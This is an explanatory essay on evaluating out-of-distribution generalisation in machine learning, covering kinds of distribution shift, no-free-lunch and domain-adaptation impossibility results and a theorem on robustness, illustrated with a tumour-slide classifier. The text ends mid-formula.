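# Evaluating out-of-distribution generalisation when the possible distribution shifts are unlimited

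## Distribution shift and the different meanings of "out of distribution"

Developers train a machine-learning model by showing it many inputs with the correct answers and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match. They then use it on inputs that nobody has labelled. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the model's ability to answer correctly when those inputs come from different conditions than the training examples, such as another city or another camera. Developers usually check for it with a test suite, a finite collection of test sets that each represent one changed condition. The conditions a model may encounter in use are unlimited, so it is unclear how much a good score on the suite establishes. Answering that question first requires defining some terms, because researchers use "out of distribution" in several senses that classify some real cases differently.

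One example will do for most of this. A company trains a classifier to read microscope slides of tissue and report whether they contain tumour. Its training slides come from three hospitals, and it then sells the software to a fourth. (WILDS, a collection of benchmarks built from shifts that occur in practice, contains a task of this kind.)

### What a held-out test guarantees

A distribution $P(X,Y)$ over slides $X$ and their correct answers $Y$ specifies how often each sort of slide occurs, and with which answer. The standard theory assumes that training and test pairs are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they are all drawn independently from the same $P$. Developers try to make this true by shuffling their labelled slides and holding some out as a test set.

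Let $f$ be the trained model, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The company wants to know the expected error,

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

which nobody can compute, since it averages over every slide that $P$ could produce. What the company can compute is the empirical error on $n$ held-out slides:

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

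The second estimates the first if the developers finished $f$ before anyone looked at the test slides. Each term in the sum is then an independent draw with mean $R_P(f)$, so the average has the same mean and converges to it as $n$ grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two errors differ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 2,000 test slides, the gap stays within about three percentage points with 95 per cent probability. The bound does not depend on how the model works or how many parameters it has.

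The guarantee has conditions. Test slides must be independent, but slides from the same patient resemble each other, so 2,000 slides from 200 patients carry less information than 2,000 independent draws. The model $f$ must also be fixed before the test set is used, and developers break this requirement if they keep adjusting the model after seeing its test score. Finally, the guarantee applies only to $P$. If the fourth hospital's slides follow another distribution $Q$, the company needs $R_Q(f)$, and a larger test set from the first three hospitals only makes the estimate of $R_P(f)$ more precise. The forum post *the true test dataset for a generalised task* notes that an ordinary test set guards against overfitting to the sample but doesn't show whether the model has overfitted to the distribution behind it.

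*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as low expected error under the test distribution. The problem is ordinary learning if the test and training distributions are the same, and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation if they differ, which is called a distribution shift.

### Kinds of shift

$Q$ can differ from $P$ in more than one place. A joint distribution factors in two ways,

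$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y),$$

and three of the usual names for shifts record which factor changes and which stays put.

**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, but not $P(Y\mid X)$. The fourth hospital has a different scanner and uses a paler stain, but a slide showing the same cells should still get the same diagnosis. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, states the condition this way and cites ImageNet-C as an example, a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with artificial corruptions.

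**Label shift** changes how common each answer is, $P(Y)$, while tumour slides and healthy slides each look the same as before. Suppose the classifier catches 90 per cent of tumours and correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy slides at every hospital. Where 5 per cent of slides contain tumour, its overall error is about 5 per cent and slightly under half of its alarms are right. At a referral centre where 40 per cent of slides contain tumour, its error is 7 per cent and 92 per cent of its alarms are right. Short definitions tend to leave out what stays fixed, which is needed to tell label shift from covariate shift. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes covariate shift as a shifted input distribution and label shift as a shifted label distribution, but label shift ordinarily changes the inputs too, because more tumours means more tumour-like slides.

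**Concept shift** changes $P(Y\mid X)$, so the same slide now has a different correct answer. This might happen, for example, if the fourth hospital's pathologists follow a newer guideline and count certain borderline lesions as tumour. Researchers use the term inconsistently. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration* applies it to the arrival of new classes, which most researchers call semantic shift. The term is better kept for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, which has no other short name.

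Concept shift can also happen without anyone revising a guideline. Yu and colleagues reproduce a toy problem from work on invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for relations which hold across several environments. A number $E$ describes the environment, and the data arise in three steps:

$$X_{inv}\sim N(0,E^2),\qquad Y=X_{inv}+N(0,E^2),\qquad X_{sp}=Y+N(0,1).$$

$X_{inv}$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_{sp}$ is a consequence of it. In the environment $E=1$, the best prediction of $Y$ is the plain average of the two inputs. Its mean squared error is 0.5, and a large enough held-out test set from that environment will confirm this figure to any desired precision. In $E=3$, the same predictor has an error of 2.5. A predictor fitted afresh there would put a weight of 0.1 on the cause and 0.9 on the consequence, and its error would be 0.9. A raw drop in score therefore combines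 two effects. Here, 0.4 of the 2.0 rise in error comes from the new environment being noisier, and 1.6 comes from the model having the wrong weights for it.

The correlation between $X_{sp}$ and the answer is usually called spurious because it helps prediction in training but changes under the shift. The usual advice is therefore that a model should rely on $X_{inv}$, whose coefficient is 1 in every environment. However, a stable coefficient does not guarantee a low error. Yu and colleagues describe the $X_{inv}$ predictor as performing consistently, which is true of its coefficient, but its error rises from 1 to 9 and is higher than the mixed predictor's in both environments.

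In a **subpopulation shift**, the groups stay the same but their proportions change. If the classifier mislabels 4 per cent of slides from older patients and 20 per cent of slides from younger patients, its error rate will be 4.8 per cent on a test set where 95 per cent of the slides come from older patients, but 12 per cent at a clinic that sees the two groups equally often.

A **domain** is one identifiable source of data with its own distribution, here one hospital. Domain generalisation means training on some domains and testing on one that was not used in training. According to Yu and colleagues, performance on datasets built for subpopulation shift is mostly measured on the model's worst group, while performance on domain-generalisation datasets is averaged over all the test data. The same classifier could do poorly on its worst group but well on average.

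A move to the fourth hospital usually brings several of these shifts at once. The University of Pennsylvania's course notes *distribution shift* treat changes in environment and in subgroups as mostly orthogonal to the other categories. This fits the example, where a single shipment of slides can reflect a new scanner, sicker patients, younger patients and a different guideline.

### "Any difference" as a definition

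A common definition of "out of distribution" requires only that $P$ and $Q$ differ. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system that learns from United Nations documents and then receives requests from ordinary users. The problem is out of distribution if those requests are "statistically different in any way", even in word frequencies or sentence length. *Explanation Shift* (2023) formally defines new data as OOD if the distribution of the new inputs, $P(X')$, differs from that of the old inputs, $P(X)$.

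Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this standard, which they call difference-in-distribution. They worry that because researchers use "out-of-distribution" ambiguously, people may believe they have made general progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

For the tumour classifier, a hospital where 31 per cent of slides contain tumour instead of 30 is out of distribution by this standard, and so is a folder of holiday photographs. A developer could truthfully report success on either as an OOD result, even though success is nearly automatic on the first and has no clear meaning on the second. The version in *Explanation Shift* is also too narrow, because it compares only inputs. If the fourth hospital sends identical slides but applies a different guideline, the data don't count as OOD, even though the classifier's answers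 have become wrong.

Other definitions apply to single inputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts any sample outside the in-distribution set as OOD. For a classifier of cats and dogs, that includes foxes and houses, but also dogs of breeds missing from the training set. A researcher who reserves the term for new categories would call the missing breed in-distribution, because the model already knows the category "dog". But a difference between distributions may not be visible in any single sample. A slide from the fourth hospital may look exactly like a slide from the first. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that, as a result, it is in general impossible to separate samples from two distributions perfectly where the distributions overlap.

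Counting an input as OOD when its probability density falls below a threshold does not fix the single-input approach. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian distribution lie in a thin shell far from its centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. An input at the centre would therefore count as in-distribution but resemble nothing in the training data.

The ambiguity affects results as well as vocabulary. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, complained that the field had little consensus on a formal definition, and compared two families of methods for detecting OOD text on 14 pairs of datasets. Methods that estimate how probable a text is consistently beat those that use a classifier's confidence when the background of the text had shifted, but the results were different when the shift was semantic. Testing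 only one kind of shift and reporting the better method "on OOD data" would therefore have misled readers about the other kind.

### Four types, and a hard case for them

In place of the single term, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data. Applied to the tumour classifier, the names have natural readings:

- *Transformed distributions*: the developers take slides from the three training hospitals and blur them, rotate them or fade the stain. They know exactly what changed, and the old labels carry over.
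- *Related distributions*: slides from the fourth hospital. The task is the same and much of the biology is too, but nobody can write down the operation that turns one hospital's slides into another's.
- *Complement distributions*: whatever the training distribution leaves out, such as tissue with a parasitic infection when the only permitted answers are "tumour" and "healthy".
- *Synthetic distributions*: slides that somebody manufactured, for instance with an image generator, or data built from equations like the three above.

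Suppose a classifier has seen breast-cancer cells many times in lymph-node tissue and is then given a slide with the same cells in liver tissue. The type of data depends on where the slide came from. It is transformed if a developer digitally cut the cells out and pasted them into a liver slide, related if a liver clinic sent the slide, and synthetic if a generator drew it. The slide could also count as complement, because the combination lies outside everything in the training set, even though "tumour" is the right answer and one the classifier can give. On these readings, the four types sort test sets by their relation to the training data. They do not partition the inputs, so the type cannot be determined by examining the slide alone.

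Newer work has finer terms for the combination itself. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image generators, describes a picture by a list of concept values. It calls a new list "compositionally out-of-distribution" if each value appeared in its own slot somewhere in training but the whole list never did. The liver slide fits this definition if the training set included liver tissue with something else in it. If the training set had no liver tissue, the slide is new in a stronger sense. The study also describes a "positional" case, in which a generator trained only on pictures with the cat on the left and the dog on the right must swap them.

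Shifts can be graded similarly for language models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses toy tasks in which a model applies transformations to a short string, such as moving every letter thirteen places along the alphabet and then rotating the string. Test items range from transformations seen in training, through sequences of transformations with some familiar parts, to sequences with no familiar parts.

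The meaning of a test score also depends on whether the tested combination is rare in the training set or absent from it. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets that Yu and colleagues list as altering backgrounds, the training set contains a few water birds on land. A test with many of them therefore involves a subpopulation shift, and a model that fails it had some examples to learn from. If the training set had contained none, the same score would be evidence about a different ability.

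Farquhar and Gal therefore offer a template for stating which shifts researchers considered. For the tumour classifier, the statement might say that it was trained on data from hospitals A, B and C and tested on data from hospital D, which supplied no training data. The organ and diagnostic guideline were the same, but the scanner, stain and patient ages differed. The statement would make no claim about other organs or guidelines. A buyer could act on this more easily than on the claim that the classifier "generalises out of distribution". Extending the result to benchmarks on which the classifier has not been tested requires a separate argument. For models that learn in several stages, the statement must also name the stage because, as *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) observes, an input can be unfamiliar relative to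 one stage and familiar relative to another.

### Answering correctly and noticing the unfamiliar

Much of the literature with "out-of-distribution" in its titles is about OOD detection, where a system has to recognise that an input is unfamiliar so that it can abstain or call a human. OOD generalisation is a different task, where the system has to answer the unfamiliar input correctly.

A model that classifies its training classes well may still fail to detect inputs from outside those classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane has features that separate cats from dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs and measured how far its internal features for the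 dog images were from those for the training classes. Using this distance to detect the dogs scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting wrong predictions. A model may correctly diagnose a paler slide from the fourth hospital even though the slide is clearly unfamiliar, and a detector that rejects it would discard a correct diagnosis. The model may also misdiagnose an ordinary slide from the first hospital. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a safety monitor by whether it discards incorrect predictions, regardless of how familiar the inputs are.

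Whether to test a model's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs or its accuracy depends on the shift. When an input belongs to a class the model has no label for, as with the parasitic infection, none of its available answers is correct, and the most it can do is recognise that the input is unfamiliar. When the scanner or the mix of patients changes, a correct answer exists, and accuracy can be measured on a labelled test set. Accuracy can also be measured under concept shift, as long as the labels follow the new hospital's guideline rather than the old one.

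## In what sense the possible shifts are unlimited, and two impossibility arguments

A statement in Farquhar and Gal's format covers only the shifts it lists. Buyers usually want the tumour classifier to be robust, meaning that its performance stays stable, at whichever hospital uses it next. There are two arguments, one from learning theory and one from logic, that robustness to every possible shift is impossible. What "every possible shift" includes depends on why the possible shifts are called unlimited, and there are four different reasons for calling them that.

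### Four reasons for calling the shifts unlimited

The simplest reason is that infinitely many distributions differ from any given one. Tumours may appear on 30 per cent of slides, or 31, or any fraction in between. This infinity is often harmless. The classifier in the label-shift example misses 10 per cent of tumours and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of healthy slides at every hospital, so where a share $p$ of slides contain tumour, its error is

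$$0.10\,p+0.05\,(1-p)=0.05+0.05\,p.$$

Two measured rates give the error for every value of $p$. A finite test covers this infinite family because the developers know, or assume, how the error depends on $p$.

Even a short list of known factors can produce more combinations than anyone could test. ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs, uses 15 corruptions such as fog and motion blur, each at five severities. If every corruption may be absent or present at one of its severities, there are

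$$6^{15}=470{,}184{,}984{,}576$$

settings. A suite that applies one corruption at a time contains $15\times 5=75$ of them, about one in six billion. At one second per setting, a full test would take nearly 15,000 years.

That figure exaggerates the practical difficulty. A setting picked at random typically has twelve or thirteen corruptions switched on, and few people could recognise the photograph either. But 2,625 of the settings combine exactly two corruptions, and some of these pairs are common, such as fog and motion blur in a photograph taken from a moving car. The 75 single-corruption scores predict a model's accuracy on such pairs only if the effects of the two corruptions combine in a known way, for instance by adding up.

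Some of the factors that can shift are ones nobody has thought to list. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) mention a model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays whose accuracy came partly from confounding details such as hooks at the edges of the images. A developer who had not noticed the hooks would have had no reason to build a test set without them, and tests with altered contrast or blur would not have revealed the problem. Because these unlisted factors can't be counted, nobody can work out what fraction of them a test suite covers.

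Finally, using a model can change its inputs, which researchers call performativity. Suppose a clinic's website shows a predicted waiting time, and patients stay away when the number is high, so that a prediction of $\theta$ minutes produces a wait of $60-0.5\,\theta$ minutes. Before the website existed, people waited 60 minutes. A model trained on those records predicts 60, and the wait drops to 30. After retraining on the new records, it predicts 30, and the wait rises to 45. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 40 minutes, the only prediction that matches the wait it produces. If each extra predicted minute cut the wait by more than a minute, the errors would grow with every round. Freiesleben and Grote note that such equilibria exist in theory but only under very demanding conditions. The final distribution did not exist before launch, so the clinic could have included it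 in a test suite only by predicting how patients would react.

### No free lunch outside the training data

Take a task with two possible answers and any trained model $f$. Let $U$ be a set of $k$ inputs that appear nowhere in the training data, and suppose that nothing is known about their correct answers. There are $2^k$ ways to label $U$. Pair each labelling with its opposite, in which every answer is flipped. If $f$ is wrong on $j$ of the inputs under one labelling, it is wrong on the other $k-j$ under the opposite one, and the two error rates average to

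$$\frac12\left(\frac{j}{k}+\frac{k-j}{k}\right)=\frac12.$$

Every labelling belongs to exactly one such pair, so the average error over all labellings is 50 per cent, whether the predictions come from a carefully trained network or a coin toss.

All $2^k$ labellings agree with the training data. Under any of them, a move into $U$ can count as pure covariate shift, because the same fixed rule labels both regions and only the inputs change. One of the labellings contradicts $f$ on every input in $U$, so no model keeps its error below 50 per cent under all shifts, or even under all covariate shifts.

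*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand. Bowls of oatmeal have three two-valued features (temperature, colour and smell), so there are eight possible bowls. Suppose a learner has tasted six of them and all were bad. Each of the other two could be good or bad, so four labellings fit the data. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both bowls right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last.

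More data from the tasted region would not help, and having more possible answers lowers the chance of being right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) works through a case with 19 possible answers and 16 unseen inputs. About 288 quintillion functions ($19^{16}$) fit the data, and for any unseen input, each possible answer comes from exactly $19^{15}$ of them. A Bayesian who starts with equal probability on every function ends with equal probability on every function that fits, and so expects to be right about an unseen input one time in 19.

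David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in the 1990s. They concern learning algorithms, the procedures that turn training data into a model. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates the central result for any two algorithms $A$ and $B$ and any training set $S$. Let $L$ be the expected loss on inputs outside $S$. Under a uniform distribution over target functions, and given common conditions on the loss,

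$$\mathbb{E}(L\mid S,A)=\mathbb{E}(L\mid S,B).$$

Cross-validation holds out parts of the training data in turn and chooses the algorithm that does best on the held-out parts. Wolpert compares it with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that does worst. By the theorem, both have the same expected loss on inputs outside the training data. Likewise, under the uniform weighting, a developer choosing among several models by their scores on a test suite would make an equally good choice for inputs outside the suite by picking the model with the worst score.

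### Domain adaptation

Real developers are rarely this ignorant. They may have unlabelled slides from the fourth hospital, and they may be confident that a given slide would get the same diagnosis anywhere. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked how far such knowledge goes. In their setting, a learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution $P$ and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution $Q$, and has to return a classifier that does well on $Q$. They measure success against a chosen class $H$ of classifiers, and consider three assumptions:

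- *Covariate shift*: $P(Y\mid X)=Q(Y\mid X)$, as before.
- *Similar inputs*: the quantity $d_H=2\sup_A|P_X(A)-Q_X(A)|$ is small, where $A$ ranges over the regions in which two classifiers from $H$ disagree.
- *A shared good classifier*: the quantity $\lambda_H=\inf_{h\in H}[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)]$ is small, so that a single member of $H$ has low error on both distributions.

A learner can fail even when covariate shift holds and the training and test inputs are similar. For every $\varepsilon>0$, there are a training distribution and a distribution of test inputs with $d_H\le\varepsilon$ such that, for any learner and any sizes of the two samples, some labelling of the test inputs satisfies covariate shift but gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 on $Q$ with probability at least 1/2. This holds whenever $H$ has a VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a class is) much smaller than the number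 of possible inputs. A companion theorem gives the same conclusion for covariate shift with $\lambda_H\le\varepsilon$, for classes such as thresholds on a line.

The proof uses evenly spaced points. Training inputs are at the odd positions and all have the label 0, while test inputs are at the even positions. No point occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds whatever the labels at the even positions are. If the points are tightly packed, no threshold classifier can tell the two sets of inputs apart much better than chance. The even points could all have the label 1, or they could all have the label 0. The learner's data are identical in both cases, so it returns the same classifier, and that classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 1. The error is therefore at least 1/2 in at least one of them.

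The assumption that the same input gets the same answer is weak when no input occurs twice, as is normal with microscope slides. The other two assumptions, that the inputs are similar and that one classifier does well on both distributions, are sufficient together, even for ordinary training. *A survey on domain adaptation theory (2020)* describes both as necessary, but they are necessary only among these three assumptions, and some other assumption might replace either. Even when the assumptions are sufficient, a learner may need many examples. According to Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the total number needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate.

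Using unlabelled slides can even increase the error. Ben-David and colleagues analyse re-weighting, a popular method that gives training examples more weight when they resemble the test inputs. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the training answer is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. All test inputs lie above 0.9. The single threshold that best fits the unweighted training data is 0.7, with 0 as the answer for everything above it. Re-weighting leads the learner to answer 1 above 0.9 instead. If the test answers are 1, as in training, this reduces the test error from 100 per cent to zero. But the learner would have the same data if the new hospital followed a different guideline and the answers were 0, and re-weighting would then raise the error from zero to 100 per cent.

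### Do all possible worlds deserve equal weight?

The obvious objection to Wolpert's theorem is that it gives equal weight to every way the world could be, and in the vast majority of these the past has no bearing on the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an early form of this objection, according to which the uniform distribution describes a random universe where learning is impossible. Unsurprisingly, all learning algorithms do equally badly there.

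Wolpert's answer in the 1990s was that if the real weighting isn't uniform, it might favour algorithm $A$ or $B$, so anyone who prefers $A$ has to show that the real weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Wolpert needs a probability distribution over possible worlds to state the result, and they see no good way to interpret those probabilities. If they are degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that a uniform prior is the only rational one. If they are physical chances, someone would have to explain what process generates worlds and why it makes them all equally likely. Wolpert himself writes that the theorems should not "be interpreted as advocating such a distribution", and treats the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms.

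The reply seems right, and it removes the reason for thinking that a good suite score is worthless, or that a tested model has the same prospects as a coin toss at the fourth hospital. A claim of robustness to all shifts still fails, because a single labelling on which the model does badly refutes it, however little weight that labelling is given. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also keep a weaker theorem that needs no weighting. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it performs badly while another such algorithm performs well. They conclude that many standard methods are better understood as taking two inputs, the data and an explicit set of assumptions, and that guarantees for these methods are relative to those assumptions.

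*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows that smoothness, a mild assumption about the world, is not enough by itself to determine how a function behaves outside the observed range. For example, $\sin x$ and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial are both smooth, and they differ by at most about 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. But at $3\pi$, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

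They trained a small neural network on the sine curve in the inner interval and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. With $x$ as input, the network had an error of 0.3 per cent inside the interval and 155.9 per cent outside. With $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead, its error was 0.3 per cent in both places. Using these inputs assumes that the pattern repeats. This second network had an error of 99.8 per cent when scored against the polynomial instead of the sine curve.

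Their theorem puts a limit on any method for telling two such curves apart from $n$ noisy observations inside the interval. If the curves differ there by $\varepsilon$ (in root mean square) and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then for at least one of the curves the method's chance of a correct verdict is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, with evenly spread observations, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0015. With 1,000 observations and noise of 0.1, the limit is 59 per cent, little better than guessing. It covers every in-distribution criterion, including a held-out test set. A million observations would separate these two curves easily, but a Taylor polynomial of higher degree lies closer still to the sine and also shoots off eventually. Labelled points just outside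 the interval are far more informative: at $x=4$ the two curves already differ by about 0.095.

### Robustness as a relation

The second impossibility argument concerns the concept of robustness itself, for which researchers have lacked an agreed definition. Freiesleben and Grote propose one with four parts. The *target* is whatever should stay stable, such as the classifier's accuracy. The *modifier* is whatever changes, such as the strength of the stain. The *domain* is the set of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ over a domain $D$ with tolerance $\alpha$ if

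$$\mathrm{dist}\big(T,\;T\mid do(M)=m\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for all } m\in D.$$

The notation $do(M)=m$, from the theory of causation, means that somebody sets $M$ to the value $m$ rather than observing that value.

Suppose accuracy is 94 per cent at the normal stain strength, the domain runs from 70 to 130 per cent of normal, and the tolerance is three points. The classifier is robust if its accuracy would stay between 91 and 97 per cent at every strength in that range. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness by what would happen under these interventions and do not require anyone to carry them out. A claim of robustness covers every intervention in the domain, although a test suite includes only a few.

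A target is rarely stable under every possible intervention on a modifier. If it were, the modifier would not be a cause of the target, and robustness would hold trivially. For example, a classifier's accuracy is robust to the colour of the hospital's front door because the colour has no effect on it.

### Hornischer's theorem

A developer might accept a limited domain and still want a safety margin that is the same everywhere, so that small changes never alter the classifier's answer. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that this wish leads to trouble. Let $\varphi$ be some behaviour of the model, such as labelling a slide "tumour". Write $\Box\varphi$ for showing that behaviour robustly, which on the simplest reading means showing it on every relevantly similar input. Hornischer leaves "trustworthy" undefined and asks only that trustworthy behaviours obey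 four principles:

- *Factivity*: if the model shows $\varphi$ robustly on an input, it shows $\varphi$ on that input.
- *Robustness*: if $\varphi$ is trustworthy, then wherever the model shows $\varphi$, it shows it robustly.
- *Countermodels*: if $\varphi$ is trustworthy and the model fails to show it somewhere, then on some input the model robustly fails to show it. For "tumour", a completely black image might serve.
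- *Moore-closure*: if $\varphi$ is trustworthy, so is the behaviour "shows $\varphi$, or robustly does not show $\varphi$". In other words, one can also trust that nobody will trick the model into $\varphi$ with a tiny change. The name comes from G. E. Moore's odd sentences of the form "$p$, but I do not know that $p$".

Together they make every trustworthy behaviour trivial, even though each looks reasonable on its own, meaning that a model that shows the behaviour on at least one input similar to a given one must show it on all inputs similar to that one. The classifier could not label one slide "tumour" and a similar slide "healthy".

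The idea is easiest to follow in a special case that needs only the second principle. Assume that "relevantly similar" means closer than some fixed distance $\varepsilon$, and that the space of realistic slides is path-connected, so one can morph any slide continuously into any other through realistic slides only. Suppose "tumour" is a trustworthy behaviour, and that the classifier gives this label to slide $s$ but not to slide $s'$.

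1. By path-connectedness, there is a continuous path $p$ with $p(0)=s$ and $p(1)=s'$.
2. A continuous path over a closed interval is uniformly continuous. So there is a $\delta>0$ such that any two moments on the path less than $\delta$ apart correspond to slides less than $\varepsilon$ apart.
3. Choose a whole number $N$ with $1/N<\delta$, and let $s_i=p(i/N)$. This gives a chain $s=s_0,s_1,\dots,s_N=s'$ in which each slide is within $\varepsilon$ of the next.
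4. The classifier labels $s_0$ "tumour". Because the behaviour is trustworthy, it is robust, so the classifier gives the same label to every slide within $\varepsilon$ of $s_0$, including $s_1$.
5. The same reasoning leads from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and so on up to $s_N=s'$. But the classifier does not label $s'$ "tumour", which is a contradiction.

So the classifier labels either every slide "tumour" or none. A smaller $\varepsilon$ only makes the chain longer.

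The general theorem does not require a path, and its proof adapts an argument about knowledge that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. A slide is *borderline* if the classifier does not label it "tumour" but does label some similar slide "tumour". Suppose a borderline slide exists. By Moore-closure, "not borderline" is a trustworthy behaviour, and it fails on this slide. By Countermodels, some slide is then robustly borderline, meaning that it and all similar slides are borderline. None of those similar slides is labelled "tumour", so the robustly borderline slide is not borderline, which is a contradiction. Hence no borderline slides exist, and the triviality follows from this together with Factivity and Robustness.

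If realistic images fall into separate clusters more than $\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier can still be both robust and useful by giving one answer per cluster. Clearly written digits might form such clusters, but images of tissue probably don't, since lesions shade into one another. The theorem also concerns robustness at every input where the behaviour occurs, so a classifier might still have a fixed margin around 99 per cent of its inputs.

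The argument also applies to distribution shift, because Hornischer allows the "inputs" to include whole deployment distributions. Suppose the behaviour is "accuracy of at least 90 per cent", and the classifier is right on 95 per cent of slides from $P$ and 55 per cent of slides from $Q$. If a share $t$ of a hospital's slides come from $Q$ and the rest from $P$, accuracy is $95-40t$ per cent, which falls below 90 once $t$ exceeds 0.125. When $t$ is just below 0.125, the classifier passes, but a slight increase in $t$ makes it fail. Mixtures like these connect any two distributions, so a pass mark cannot have a fixed safety margin around every passing distribution unless the classifier passes on all mixtures or on none.

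Freiesleben and Grote's definition avoids this result because it compares accuracy at each step with a fixed reference rather than with the previous step, so the comparisons don't form a chain. With $P$ as the reference and a tolerance of five points, the classifier is robust over all mixtures with $t\le0.125$.

### Weaker notions of robustness

Hornischer considers two ways of weakening the fixed margin. The non-uniform version requires only that each input have some margin, which may shrink towards zero near a decision boundary. Nontrivial behaviours can be robust in this sense, but the Countermodels principle fails because no input can be robustly borderline. A borderline input now lies exactly on the edge of the "tumour" region, and every neighbourhood of an edge point, however small, contains points inside the region.

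Without a minimum margin, almost every answer counts as robust. Suppose a network gives each image a score and the classifier answers "stop sign" when the score exceeds 0.9. Typical networks compute continuous functions, so a score above 0.9 stays above 0.9 under all sufficiently small changes to the image. The answer "stop sign" is therefore robust for every such network, including an untrained one. If the score is 0.90001 and can change by up to 100 for each unit of distance, the guaranteed margin is one ten-millionth of a unit. Requiring a minimum margin would bring back the fixed version and its problem. Hornischer suggests using a notion of similarity closer to human perception instead, but there is no agreed notion of this kind.

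The probabilistic version replaces "all similar inputs" with "most". Each input $s$ has a probability distribution $M_s$ that favours inputs similar to $s$, and $\varphi$ is robust at $s$ if the probability that the model shows $\varphi$ on an input drawn from $M_s$ is above some threshold $\tau$. Hornischer gives a two-input example with $\tau=2/3$, in which the model shows $\varphi$ on input $a$ but not on input $b$. $M_a$ gives $a$ a probability of 3/4, so $\varphi$ is robust at $a$. $M_b$ gives each input a probability of 1/2, so at $b$ the model neither robustly shows $\varphi$ nor robustly fails to. The behaviour is not trivial, and Countermodels is again the principle that fails, because the model doesn't robustly fail to show $\varphi$ at either input.

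Hornischer regards this version as promising but unfinished. It is less permissive than the non-uniform one, but still gives the developer less than they wanted. Suppose an ordinary decision boundary is roughly flat up close, and $M_s$ is bell-shaped and centred on $s$. For a slide just on the "tumour" side, only about half the probability falls on that side, which is below a threshold of 0.7. So "tumour" is not robust on every slide that receives the label, and the developer has to settle for robustness on most of them. A high probability of keeping the label under random changes also gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare change that works, such as a particular sticker on a stop sign. Somebody also has to choose $M_s$, and that choice determines which changes matter and how much.

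### Claims about a stated shift space

Both arguments depend on a broad set of possibilities. The no-free-lunch argument assumes that the unseen region can be labelled in any way, and Hornischer's chain assumes that a series of small steps leads from one answer to the other. Stating the shift space, the set of shifts that a claim covers, can rule out both assumptions. For example, if the space contains only the training hospitals' own slides with a stain between 70 and 130 per cent of normal, the slides keep their original diagnoses.

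But naming a smaller space is not enough. In the example with odd and even points, the labels at the odd points would give no information about those at the even points, even if the claim were precisely limited to the even points. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) states explicitly that a guarantee needs structural assumptions relating the region where the learner has observations to the region where it is evaluated.

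*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives an example of what such an assumption can achieve. With no restriction on the possible domains, good performance on the training domains guarantees nothing about new ones, however many training domains there are. If the inputs for each answer follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, performance does carry over for linear classifiers, to within $\varepsilon$ and with probability $1-\delta$, once the number of training domains is of the order of

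$$\frac{|\mathcal Y|^2\,\big(d+\log(|\mathcal Y|/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

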